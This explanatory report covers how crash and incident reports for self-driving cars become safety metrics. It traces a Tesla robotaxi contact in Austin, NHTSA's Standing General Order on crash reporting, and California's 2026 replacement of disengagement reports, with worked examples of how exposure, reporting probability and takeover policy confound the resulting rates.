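# Incident reports and safety metrics for deployed AI systems

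## How an event becomes a safety number

An incident report is a record of something that went wrong with a system in use. A safety metric is a number computed from such records, usually a rate such as crashes per million miles or harmful answers per million conversations. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have used both for decades, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) credits systematic monitoring with safety gains in those fields. The AI field started using them late. Since 2021 the US government has required companies that make or run self-driving cars to report certain crashes, and California began collecting reports from companies that test such cars there even earlier. Laws that require developers of general AI systems, such as chatbots and coding assistants, to report failures are newer and cover much less.

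A published rate is produced in several steps. Someone notices an event, a company checks it against a rule and reports it, a regulator publishes the report, and an analyst divides the number of reports by the miles driven. Events drop out or change category along the way, as one very small crash in Texas shows.

### One contact in Austin

In June 2025 Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, using self-driving cars with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. Stumpf (2025), in *A Tesla Robotaxi Already Had Its First Accident*, describes what happened to a rider who publishes videos as DirtyTesla. The car failed to enter a pizzeria's car park, ended the ride and let him out beside the entrance. After he started filming, the car turned its wheels and drove at a Toyota Camry parked inches away, stopping when its tyre touched the Camry's door. According to Engadget's *A Tesla robotaxi inexplicably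 drove into a parked car*, the monitor eventually moved to the driver's seat and drove off.

The rider posted his video on 24 June and described the event as a tight squeeze. He believed that the monitor had stopped the car in time, which would have made it a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. He later saw that the tyre had touched the door, and he posted a second video on 2 July. For about a week, the video was public but not recognised as showing a crash. If a passenger had not happened to be filming, the public might never have heard of it.

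Whether the contact legally counts as a crash depends on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, which sets the rules for when a company must report. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that "results or allegedly results" in damage, injury or death. Stumpf judged the damage to be minor or non-existent, so whether this contact qualifies may depend on whether anyone alleges damage. When a self-driving car strikes another vehicle, the crash is reportable even if the damage comes to less than $1,000. The road must be open to the public, and the automated system must have been active at some moment from 30 seconds before the impact onwards. The company has "notice" once it receives information from any source, including press articles, whether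 or not it has checked the facts. For a crash this minor, it then has until the 15th of the following month to file.

The 30-second clause is there because control can change hands just before an impact. In New Orleans in September 2026, a test driver for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, took over from the automated system and then hit a traffic cone and a fire hydrant. Waymo still reported the crash, as the copy of the filing in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* shows. A Waymo van that left the road in Los Angeles and hit several parked cars did more harm than the Tesla, but Waymo said in CBS News' *Out-of-control Waymo with driver behind the wheel crashes into parked cars* that a person was driving. That crash falls outside the federal count if the automated system was off for the full 30 seconds before it.

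EVWire (2026) lists 17 Tesla robotaxi reports for July 2025 to March 2026, but that period starts a week after the first video, so the list does not settle whether Tesla reported the Camry contact. NHTSA puts the reports it receives in a file that it updates monthly and that anyone can download. The agency removes the exact day and part of the vehicle's identification number. Companies may also ask it to withhold the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions for which its maker designed the system). Those three fields contain much of what a reader needs to understand a crash. Tesla asked for redactions, and when its narratives later came out, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that a remote human operator had been driving in at least two of the crashes.

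An entry in the file also doesn't mean that the automated car did anything wrong. For example, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a record of an SUV reversing into a Waymo car parked at a San Francisco kerb.

The last step is to divide the number of crashes by the miles driven. Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi had 3 more crashes, now 7 total* compares Tesla's crash reports with the 250,000 miles the company said its robotaxis drove from late June to early November 2025. Four crashes over that distance is one per 62,500 miles, and seven is one per roughly 36,000. The second rate is valid only if all seven crashes happened during those months. Both rates are for cars with a monitor on board who could intervene.

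### Three factors in every count

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three things: how readily people notice and report them, how much use the system gets, and how often that use ends in harm. As a formula:

expected reports = exposure × true event rate × reporting probability

A failure event is any occurrence that a stated rule counts as a failure. Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure event could have occurred, measured in units such as miles, tasks or conversations. The true event rate is the number of failure events per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that someone notices a failure event and a report of it reaches the count.

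The first row of the table shows a hypothetical fleet that drives a million miles in its first year, has 20 crashes, and reports half of them. The other rows show four possible second years.

| | Miles | True crashes per million miles | Share reported | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Twice the driving | 2 million | 20 | 50% | 20 |
| Twice the danger | 1 million | 40 | 50% | 20 |
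| Full reporting | 1 million | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| Four times the driving, half the danger | 4 million | 10 | 50% | 20 |

Someone who knows only that reports rose from 10 to 20 cannot tell which of these second years occurred. The count doubles even in the bottom row, where the cars became twice as safe.

Dividing by miles accounts for how far a fleet drives, but reports per mile still equal the true event rate times the reporting probability. The fleet that became twice as dangerous and the fleet that began to report everything therefore both have 20 reports per million miles. Report counts also vary by chance, which is why the formula gives *expected* reports. If crashes happen independently and a fleet averages two reports a year, it will get four or more in about one year out of seven even if nothing has changed.

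Changing the reporting rule can also change the number. Until June 2025, companies had to report every crash of an automated driving system. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that less serious crashes now count only if the expected damage exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or hit the other vehicle. This lowers the true event rate in the formula without any change on the road, because fewer occurrences qualify as events.

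The federal file held 22 Tesla robotaxi reports in July 2026 and 43 about three months later, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article its publisher says was written with AI and then edited. Because the file is cumulative, the rate of new reports rose much more than the total did. Tesla had meanwhile begun public rides in a new model, the Cybercab. More driving may well explain the increase, but the count alone is not enough to confirm that.

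### Who is driving, and who is watching

The federal order takes its categories from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human has to pay full attention throughout. Millions of privately owned cars have this kind of driver assistance. An automated driving system (ADS) is one at Levels 3 to 5, which performs the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take back control on request. At Level 4, no human has to be ready as long as the car stays within its operating limits, and Level 5 has no such limits.

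Whether a crash becomes public depends on the label. A Level 2 crash must be reported only if someone is killed or taken to hospital, an air bag goes off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. If a private owner's Tesla had nudged the same Camry with driver assistance on, no report would have been required. Crashes involving the same model of car can appear in both files. Of the eight Cybercab crashes that AutoGuide found, four were in the ADS file and four, from test cars with a human at the wheel, were in the Level 2 file.

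A system's automation level doesn't depend on whether a human is supervising it. A company that tests an ADS usually puts a safety driver in the car, and the system still counts as an ADS under the federal order. The safety driver prevents some of the crashes that the software would have caused, so the crash rate in testing reflects both the software and the driver. The driver's interventions are also evidence, and California long collected them in the form of disengagements, the occasions when autonomous mode ended because the system failed or the driver took over. In a driverless service, failures that a safety driver would have caught can become crashes, and the company depends on sensors, remote staff and bystanders to learn of them. Tesla's Austin service began with an arrangement between these two, using a monitor who, according to TechSpot, carried a kill switch.

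General AI systems need their own vocabulary. A model is a trained network that takes in text or images and produces text, images or commands. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, with the result of each step feeding into the next. The harness is the software that gives the model tasks and tools and manages its memory during a test. The test environment is everything the agent can act on during the test, such as files, websites, accounts and other machines, whether real or simulated. A measured failure rate applies to the combination of model, harness and test environment, because the same model may fail more often with a worse harness or wider permissions, much as the same driving software may do worse in fog.

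### Why the evidence comes from cars

Most of what anyone knows about turning failures into rates comes from self-driving cars, because companies must report crashes under a public rule and outsiders can learn or estimate how far the cars drove. But according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies need not tell the agency how many vehicles they run or how many miles those vehicles cover, and the agency does not adjust its crash counts for either. The mileage has to come from elsewhere, often from the companies, who choose what to publish. Tesla's safety report of October 2026 gave 3.11 million driverless miles since January, according to AutoGuide, and left out miles driven with a monitor on board. NHTSA's crash data include crashes from both kinds of driving, so dividing Tesla's crashes by its published miles gives a rate that is too high, by an amount only Tesla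 can calculate.

For general AI systems, both incident counts and data on use are mostly missing. Mengesha and colleagues find that for most kinds of harm, the data on use either do not exist or are not public. Nobody outside the companies knows how many conversations take place or how many decisions a system makes. Reporting duties in the European Union, California and New York cover only some developers and some harms, and the reports companies file generally do not become public. Researchers therefore rely on collections of news stories.

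The Camry contact also appears in one of these collections, a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The monitor uses AI to sort news articles into incidents, where an AI system contributed to actual harm, and hazards, where it might have. Its entry, *Tesla Robotaxi's First Collision Highlights Autonomous Driving Safety Concerns* (2025), is dated 6 July, almost two weeks after the rider's first video, and is based on about twenty articles from Chinese-language outlets. The monitor automatically labelled the event an incident on the grounds that the collision damaged property, though Stumpf was unsure whether it had. Such a database easily picks up a scrape that makes news on another continent, but it probably misses bad advice that a chatbot gives one person in private. In the formula, this difference is entirely in the reporting probability.

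### What a report is good for

How much the missing factors matter depends on what the reader wants from the reports. Learning from a single case requires a full account of what happened, but not mileage. NHTSA built its system for this purpose. The agency expects about 5,400 ADS crash reports and 3,700 Level 2 reports a year, and an analyst spends around fifteen minutes on most of them, looking for crashes that deserve a closer look and for patterns that may point to a defect. CBS News reported that Waymo had to recall more than 1,200 cars because their software made them run into chains and gates. Such a finding doesn't depend on the fleet's crash rate. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, takes a similar approach for NHTSA, sorting 1,493 crashes by what the vehicle was doing beforehand. A companion analysis, Espeland's *Crash Scenarios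 Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (2026), states that it makes no safety claims.

To detect a trend, one needs the exposure in each period, or at least its growth, and a counting rule that stayed the same. The probability that an event is reported can be unknown, as long as it is steady. If a company reports a third of its crashes in both years, dividing one year's reports per mile by the other's cancels the third and leaves the change in the true crash rate. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers for this reason. But the reporting probability changes when press interest surges or a company installs better sensors, and both are likely with a new technology.

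Comparing two systems is harder than tracking one over time, because the reporting probability must be the same for both or known for each. If two makers sell equally safe cars that drive equally far, but one receives crash data over the air and learns of 90% of its crashes while the other relies on customer complaints and learns of 30%, the first will report three times as many. NHTSA warns against comparing companies' counts partly for this reason. The bias makes companies that look harder for crashes appear less safe. The driving must also be comparable. In the 43 Tesla robotaxi reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph, according to AutoGuide, and none of the crashes happened on a highway, so the reports offer little basis for comparison with a fleet that carries passengers on highways at 65 mph.

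## California's disengagement reports and what replaced them

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for self-driving cars. Under a 2014 rule, companies testing on the state's public roads reported their disengagements to the DMV every year, and the press regularly covered the figures. In April 2026 the DMV adopted regulations that replace these reports with several narrower ones.

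### The old rule and its record

Section 227.50 of California's regulations defined a disengagement as the deactivation of autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. The second condition covers a driver who steers away from trouble even when every part of the car is working as designed.

For each disengagement, the company reported the type of road and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had ended autonomous mode. It described the cause in its own words. It also reported how many miles its cars had driven in autonomous mode, so readers could calculate a rate from the file alone, which isn't possible with the federal crash data.

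California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the car or its rides to the public. Companies had to report on both kinds of testing but not on deployment, as California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains. They also didn't have to report simulated driving, driving on private roads or in other states, or systems below Level 3. The reports therefore stopped covering a company's driving when it began to carry paying passengers in large numbers.

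The yearly mileage in the remaining record was unsteady. The figures for 2023 come from The Robot Report, those for 2024 from the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and the last from the 2026 release.

| Twelve months to 30 November | Test miles | With a safety driver | Driverless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9,068,861 | 5,801,069 | 3,267,792 |
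| 2024 | 4,498,066 | 3,945,171 | 552,895 |
| 2025 | more than 9 million | no split in the release | no split in the release |

Driverless test miles fell by more than 80% between the first year and the second. These totals alone don't show whether companies drove less or moved their cars to deployment permits. The 2026 release gives neither the number of companies nor the total number of disengagements, so a reader has to work out both from the companies' own filings. The DMV also warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

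People compared disengagement rates anyway. For 2018, Waymo reported 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one in roughly 11,000 miles. That figure is now only of historical interest because Waymo's commercial rides fall outside the reports. A more recent comparison involves Nuro, which is working with Uber on a robotaxi service. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposes Uber's plans, pointed out that Nuro drove 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and only 646 in 2025. The group presented this more than threefold increase in the disengagement rate as evidence against the technology. The rate alone doesn't show whether Nuro's software got worse, because it also depends on when drivers choose to take over and where they drive.

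### When the driver decides to step in

Suppose a company tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel any doubt, and they take over 200 times in 100,000 miles. The company then repeats the test with the same software on the same roads, but tells the drivers to wait until the car is clearly making a mistake, and they take over 20 times. Miles per disengagement have risen from 500 to 5,000 without any change to the system.

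Suppose also that the car would have crashed twice if nobody had touched the controls, and that the drivers prevented both crashes under either policy. Then one takeover in a hundred was necessary under the cautious policy, and one in ten under the permissive one. Anyone thinking of removing the driver would want to know how many crashes the drivers prevented, but that number can't be worked out from either takeover rate.

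The calculation resembles the one for crash reports:

takeovers = miles × doubtful situations per mile × share in which the driver takes over

Better software reduces the number of doubtful situations, but a company's instructions, its training and how nervous its drivers are determine how often they take over in those situations. If an update halves the number of doubtful situations, the cautious company's reported takeovers will fall from 200 to 100, which is still five times the 20 that the permissive company reports with the old software. Takeover policy is a confounder, a second cause that varies along with the one being studied. To remove its effect, an outsider would need to know what each company told its drivers and when those instructions changed, which the rule didn't require companies to disclose.

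The choice of roads has a similar effect. A company may test on any public road in California with a safety driver on board, according to the state DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), so each company decides how hard its test is. For example, software might need one takeover per 10,000 miles on freeways and one per 500 miles in cities. If four-fifths of the driving is in cities, it will need 162 takeovers in 100,000 miles, or one per 617 miles. If four-fifths is on freeways, it will need 48, or one per 2,083 miles. These rates happen to be close to Nuro's two figures. Consumer Watchdog's comparison doesn't show whether Nuro changed its roads, its driver instructions or its software, and a change in any of them could account for a difference that large.

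A company can therefore lower its disengagement rate without improving its cars. It can test them in quiet suburbs, where the software encounters fewer of the situations it can't yet handle. Or it can ask its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which is worse because it leaves them less time to prevent a crash. A low rate may result from excellent software or from dangerous testing. The DMV's documents don't accuse any company of gaming the figures in these ways, but companies had an incentive to do so as long as journalists and investors treated the rate as a score.

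Companies and motorists' groups complained that the reports were inconsistent. Apple told the DMV that permit holders reported disengagements differently and that the resulting press coverage confused the public. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its driverless testing rules records that the AAA motoring clubs asked for more specific and consistent reports while the state was writing those rules.

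Apple proposed counting a takeover only if an unexpected event or failure had forced the driver to act to prevent a crash or traffic violation. Planned handovers, at places where the company had trained its drivers to switch the system off, would not count. This would remove most of the 180-takeover difference between the cautious company and the permissive one. But someone would have to determine, for every takeover, whether a crash or violation would otherwise have followed.

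### Replaying a takeover

Once the driver has taken over, nobody can observe what the software would have done next. Engineers try to find out through counterfactual replay, in which they rebuild the scene in a simulator from the car's sensor recordings, remove the driver's intervention, and let the software keep driving. If the simulated car hits something, they count the takeover as necessary. An accurate replay would correct for differences in takeover policy, since it would produce two crashes from the cautious company's 200 takeovers and the same two from the permissive company's 20.

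Small errors in the simulation can reverse the result, however. For example, a test car might be travelling at 10 metres per second, about 22 mph, towards a cyclist who has stopped in its lane. The driver brakes early. In the replay, the software begins to brake 12 metres from the cyclist, at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 10 metres, so it stops with two metres to spare. If the real system would have reacted 0.3 seconds later than the simulated one, it would have had only nine metres left and would have hit the cyclist at about 3 metres per second. The replay would then wrongly classify the driver's takeover as unnecessary, when it had prevented a collision.

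The other people in the scene are even harder to simulate. After the takeover, the recording shows how the cyclist responded to a car under human control. The car behaves differently in the replay, and the cyclist might have too, so the engineers must replace the recorded cyclist with a model. The software will look safe if the simulated cyclist always gets out of the way, and dangerous if the cyclist never reacts. The result also depends on whether the engineers replay the software version that was in the car or a later one with the fault fixed, and on how many seconds they simulate.

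Companies are in the best position to run such replays because they know their own systems best, but they also have an interest in the outcome. Replays are useful for deciding which takeovers to study first. If companies also used them to decide which takeovers to make public, a regulator would have to check the simulator, the model of other road users and the choice of software. California's new rules instead require companies to report every qualifying failure, whatever their simulations predict would have happened.

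### The rules adopted in 2026

The DMV announced the change on 28 April 2026 in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For companies that are testing, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out these reports:

| Report | What triggers it | How often | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-failure takeover | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Monthly | 120 days after the rules take effect |
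| Vehicle immobilization | A driverless car stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve or drive it | Monthly | 120 days after the rules take effect |
| Hard braking | The system sheds at least 3 m/s of speed, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Monthly | 120 days after the rules take effect |
| Collision | A crash in California that the federal order makes reportable | Federal deadlines | No delay in the text |
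| Mileage | Any autonomous test driving on public roads | Monthly | 120 days after the rules take effect |

If the rules took effect on the day of adoption, the 120 days ended on 26 August 2026. Reports on system failures, immobilizations and mileage are due in the middle of the following month, so those for September, the first full month, are due by 15 October. Braking reports are due by the 30th. A company with nothing to report must tell the DMV so, which makes it harder to pass off a missing report as a month without failures. The last annual disengagement release covers driving up to 30 November 2025, which leaves a gap of roughly nine months before the new series starts.

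For each system-failure takeover, the company must give the date, the time and the coordinates to four decimal places, which locates the event to within about ten metres. The old reports identified the location only by type of road. The company must also assign the cause to a category, such as a software or hardware issue, weather, construction or the actions of other road users, and explain it in language a non-technical person can follow.

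The list includes immobilizations because driverless cars, as they became common, sometimes stopped in the road. The DMV received reports of these stops from 2021, and in December 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into them at Cruise, a robotaxi company then operating in San Francisco. Companies didn't have to report the stops to the state. When the California DMV proposed the rule, it explained that remote staff resolve many of the stops by advising the car, and that it wanted reports of the rest, where someone had to go and retrieve the vehicle. A disengagement count could hardly capture these events, because a driverless car has no test driver to take over.

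Collision reports follow the federal system, and California will keep using the June 2025 version of the federal order even if NHTSA rescinds it. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see an autonomous car break a traffic law. These notices are the only new source of data in which someone outside the company decides that an event has occurred. The company must send each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked it for priority review.

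Commercial services may also become more visible. The disengagement rule exempted deployment, where most paid rides take place. Under the proposal it described in February 2026, the DMV planned to collect data on system failures, immobilizations and mileage in deployment as well as in testing.

### Why the DMV gave up on disengagements

The California DMV's draft of April 2025 would have kept disengagement reports, made them monthly, and added the new reports alongside them, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get A Revised Regulatory Load If New DMV Law*. Carmakers had already objected to more reporting in an earlier draft, when Puro (2024), writing for their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, called the expanded requirements impracticable and overly burdensome. After the 2025 comment period, the DMV decided to count system failures instead, an idea that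 its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* credits to commenters.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules explains why the department replaced disengagement reports. Disengagements, immobilizations and system failures all describe moments when the automated system stops driving. Commenters argued that disengagements have the weakest connection with safety of the three, because test drivers often switch the system off for routine or discretionary reasons. The DMV agreed and concluded that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also wanted to spare companies from reporting events unrelated to safety.

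The example of the two takeover policies supports much of this reasoning. If 198 of 200 takeovers prevented nothing, the total mostly reflects how cautious the drivers were. The new count also removes a company's incentive to discourage early takeovers, which used to make its published figure worse.

The DMV's account of the old rule is less convincing. Section 227.50 covered only detected failures and cases in which safe operation required the driver to take over, but the DMV describes it as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Switching the system off at the end of a shift met neither condition. If companies filled their reports with such events, they were reporting more than the rule required, and the DMV could have put routine handovers in a separate category and kept the rest.

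### Who decides what counts as a malfunction

The new trigger is a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving and leads the test driver to take over. The definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". In December 2025 the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, which runs the city's streets and public transport, objected that the new term was even more problematic than "disengagement" and appeared to be "entirely subjective" (SFMTA, 2025). The agency didn't oppose a replacement in principle.

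Suppose a car pulls out to pass a parked lorry while a cyclist is coming up behind, and the test driver brakes because the gap seems too small. The sensors were all working, and the software had seen the cyclist and calculated that there was room. Under the old rule, the company had to ask whether safe operation required the driver to act, but now it must ask whether anything malfunctioned. It could argue that nothing did, because the software performed as designed and the driver merely preferred a larger gap. It could also accept that software which misjudges gaps isn't driving reliably. The new rule's text supports either reading, and a company that chooses the first doesn't have to report the event.

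The list of causes suggests that the DMV had the broader reading in mind, because a company can attribute a system failure to weather or the actions of other road users, which are not malfunctions in the ordinary sense. The DMV also promised a standard template with a data dictionary that defines every field. SFMTA asked to see the template, noting that the DMV had not released it or several others for public review. A precise dictionary could settle many borderline cases, so the amount of discretion depends partly on a document that critics could not read when they commented.

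The new rule probably gives companies more discretion than the old one, even though it removes the most convenient excuse for not reporting by disregarding simulations. Under the old rule, the car automatically recorded each switch from autonomous to manual control, and the company then decided whether safety had required it. That left some room for judgement, as Apple's complaint about inconsistent reporting shows. Under the new rule, the company has to diagnose the cause of a takeover, and often only its own engineers have the data to do so. The DMV may request sensor records and camera footage from up to 30 seconds before a failure, but if the company decides that a takeover involved no malfunction, the department has no entry to ask about.

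A count of all takeovers would have helped the DMV check how companies classified them. If two companies each reported 200 takeovers, but one classed five as system failures and the other classed 60, the DMV could ask both to explain how they sort them. Without the totals, the DMV would see only the five and the 60, and the first company would appear twelve times as reliable as the second.

Takeover policy still confounds the count, though its effect may now run in the opposite direction. Cautious drivers raised the count under the old rule, but they can lower it under the new one by taking over before a malfunction becomes apparent. Suppose that the software in the earlier example would have malfunctioned visibly 20 times in 100,000 miles. A company with permissive drivers would report all 20. If another company's cautious drivers take over before five of these become apparent, it reports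 15, so it appears to have a quarter fewer malfunctions with identical software. This bias favors the safer testing practice, which is at least better than penalizing it as the old rule did.

Precautionary takeovers were also informative. Many were near misses, or moments that an experienced driver thought might become one. They far outnumbered failures, so they could reveal a pattern sooner. Thirty takeovers at one junction in a month would suggest that the software handles that junction badly, even if the company classed none of them as a malfunction. Companies still keep records of these takeovers and can learn from them, but the DMV, cities and independent researchers no longer routinely receive them.

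### Braking, blocked lanes and missing miles

Hard braking might fill part of the gap, because the car measures it and nobody has to judge whether it was justified. The DMV set the threshold high so that companies would not have to report ordinary careful driving, which the public might mistake for danger. It limited the reports to roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more because, it said, unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. SFMTA replied that San Francisco, where most of the state's automated driving has taken place, has virtually no such roads apart from freeways, so the city would probably generate no braking reports. Pedestrians and cyclists are rarely on freeways, and a car can kill them at well below 35 mph. SFMTA asked the DMV to at least include any hard braking that involved a vulnerable road user, but the adopted text has no such clause.

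The DMV still supported the measure, while acknowledging that sudden braking can mean either that the car responded well to something unforeseeable or that it had been driving too fast for the situation. Companies must report what kind of object made the car brake, how far away it was and how quickly the car was closing on it, which helps to tell these apart. They don't have to explain what caused the event or what they did about it, because the DMV dropped that requirement as too laborious.

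The definition of immobilization also leaves questions open. It applies to stops in an "active travel lane", and SFMTA asked who decides whether a lane is active, giving the forecourt of a fire station as an example. The definition also sets no time limit, so a car that blocks the street for 20 minutes while waiting for remote staff to answer its call for help might not count as unable to continue. Companies must also report whether a stopped car was interfering with an emergency scene, but the agency said they may be poor judges of this. In one case, cars had driven up to an emergency and then reported that they could not move because the responders were too close.

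Local agencies also wanted mileage to match these counts. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority urged the DMV to specify rates per mile for collisions, injuries, deaths, immobilizations and disengagements, and to collect the data needed to calculate them (SFCTA, 2025). Six months before its December letter, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency had asked for mileage by county and by large city, and for public reports with exact locations (SFMTA, 2025). Companies now report miles monthly for each permit and vehicle, which is an improvement, but they don't have to break the miles down by place.

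The DMV will learn where each system failure happened to within ten metres, but not how far the cars drove in each city, which it would need to compare failure rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles. The braking reports also lack matching mileage, because companies count events only on faster roads but report mileage for all roads. The DMV can request more information after an incident, and companies can publish local mileage voluntarily. Otherwise, the new data will support statewide rates for each company and a map of where failures happened, but not local rates.

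## Federal crash reports for automated vehicles

California's new collision reports take their definition of a crash from NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, which applies nationwide. NHTSA issued the order in June 2021 because its older early-warning rules were too slow and too narrow for automated vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, carmakers filed those older reports only quarterly, did not identify which vehicles had automation, and could leave out a death if nobody had made a claim or alleged a defect. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle agencies, says the order is the only current mechanism that gives NHTSA timely, mandatory data of this kind. The current version, the third amendment, took effect on 16 June 2025.

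### Which companies and which crashes

The order applies only to the companies on its list. The list originally had 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and now has 106, including carmakers, suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia, and developers of driverless lorries and shuttles. A start-up that puts automated cars on the road does not have to report crashes until NHTSA adds it to the list and serves it with the order. If a carmaker, a software developer and a fleet operator share responsibility for one car, a single report is enough unless another of them has materially different information.

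The order's 30-second window also covers failed attempts to switch the automation on. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA defends the window's length partly on the grounds that drivers can be confused about whether the car is driving itself. It adds that changing the window would make new reports hard to compare with old ones.

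A car can also count as involved in a crash without touching anything. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the van behind it swerves into a lamp post, the definition covers the robotaxi once someone alleges that its braking contributed to the crash. The reporting deadline depends on the crash's outcome and the type of automation.

| Outcome | ADS | Level 2 assistance | Before June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
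| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days | 1 day, with an update within 10 |
| A vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days | 1 day, with an update within 10 |
| An air bag deploys | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report | 5 days |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | 15th of next month | No report | 15th of next month, ADS only |
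| Less damage; the automated car was alone or hit something | 15th of next month | No report | 15th of next month, ADS only |
| Less damage; another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report | 15th of next month, ADS only |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash, which may be weeks after it happens. The victim may have been in any of the vehicles or on foot, and a crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist can qualify even if that person is unhurt. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the faster deadline used to apply to crashes "involving" a vulnerable road user and now applies to the "strike" of one. Read literally, the new text may leave out a cyclist who rides into the side of a stopped robotaxi and is only bruised.

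The report form has fields for the vehicle's make and model, the type of road and its surface, what the car hit, how the car was moving before the crash, the worst alleged injury, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and a narrative of the crash. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

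### What the third amendment removed

The amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report a crash, which probably did little harm. NHTSA explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while its own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contact the agency directly after a serious crash. The amendment ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, which California now requires for its own counts. This reduced paperwork, but a company with no entries in the federal file for March may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them.

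For Level 2 cars, the amendment ended the requirement to report crashes whose only listed consequence was a tow. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticises this change in particular. The organisation, which tests cars, also calls the amendment a missed opportunity because it did nothing about companies that report too few crashes. A car can need towing after hitting a barrier at an angle that doesn't trigger the air bags, and such a crash may be as informative about lane-keeping software as one that puts someone in hospital.

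The exclusion in the last row of the table is meant to filter out cases in which someone bumps into a stationary automated car. NHTSA argues that reports of such "fender benders" rarely give it anything to act on. That's plausible for a robotaxi waiting at a red light, but a car that brakes without cause will also be hit from behind, and the first of those crashes may well cause less than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA acknowledges that automated technology can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, and it relies on more serious crashes, consumer complaints and press reports to reveal such a fault.

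The filter also changes the mix of crash types in the file. Struck-from-behind crashes will make up a smaller share of reports after June 2025 than before, regardless of any change in actual crashes, so a falling share is not evidence that the cars now brake more smoothly.

### Three dates

The original order was to last three years, until June 2024, and a later version moved the expiry to April 2026. In late 2024, a transition team for the incoming administration recommended abolishing the programme, according to a Reuters story cited by Consumer Reports. The third amendment instead set a new term of three years from 24 April 2025, so the duty to report now runs until April 2028.

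Under a federal paperwork law, NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect the reports. The office last gave a three-year approval on 6 March 2023. On 4 March 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) announced that the agency would seek an extension of a "currently approved" collection. By late May it was asking for the "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed. Under the same law, nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number, so a company might have had an argument for not filing during the gap. But companies kept filing, and NHTSA published data up to 15 May.

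A permanent rule would remove the need for these renewals. *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, a note by the law firm Honigman from before the third amendment, said that the agency would publish a proposal that November. According to the note, the proposal might widen the range of reportable incidents and require companies to report their fleet sizes and miles travelled. In May 2026, NHTSA was still only planning the rule and did not say whether it would require companies to report mileage.

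### What the reports describe

Based on earlier reports, NHTSA expects about 2,810 of its yearly ADS reports to arrive on the five-day track and 2,615 on the monthly one. If that is right, slightly more than half of reported ADS crashes involve a hospital visit, a struck pedestrian or cyclist, an air bag, a tow or a death. The forecasts don't break the crashes down by company. For Tesla's robotaxis, CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) found 14 crashes by February 2026, two of them with minor injuries. The five most recent, from December and January, damaged property but injured nobody. The total of 43 that AutoGuide later found therefore includes many crashes from the spring and summer.

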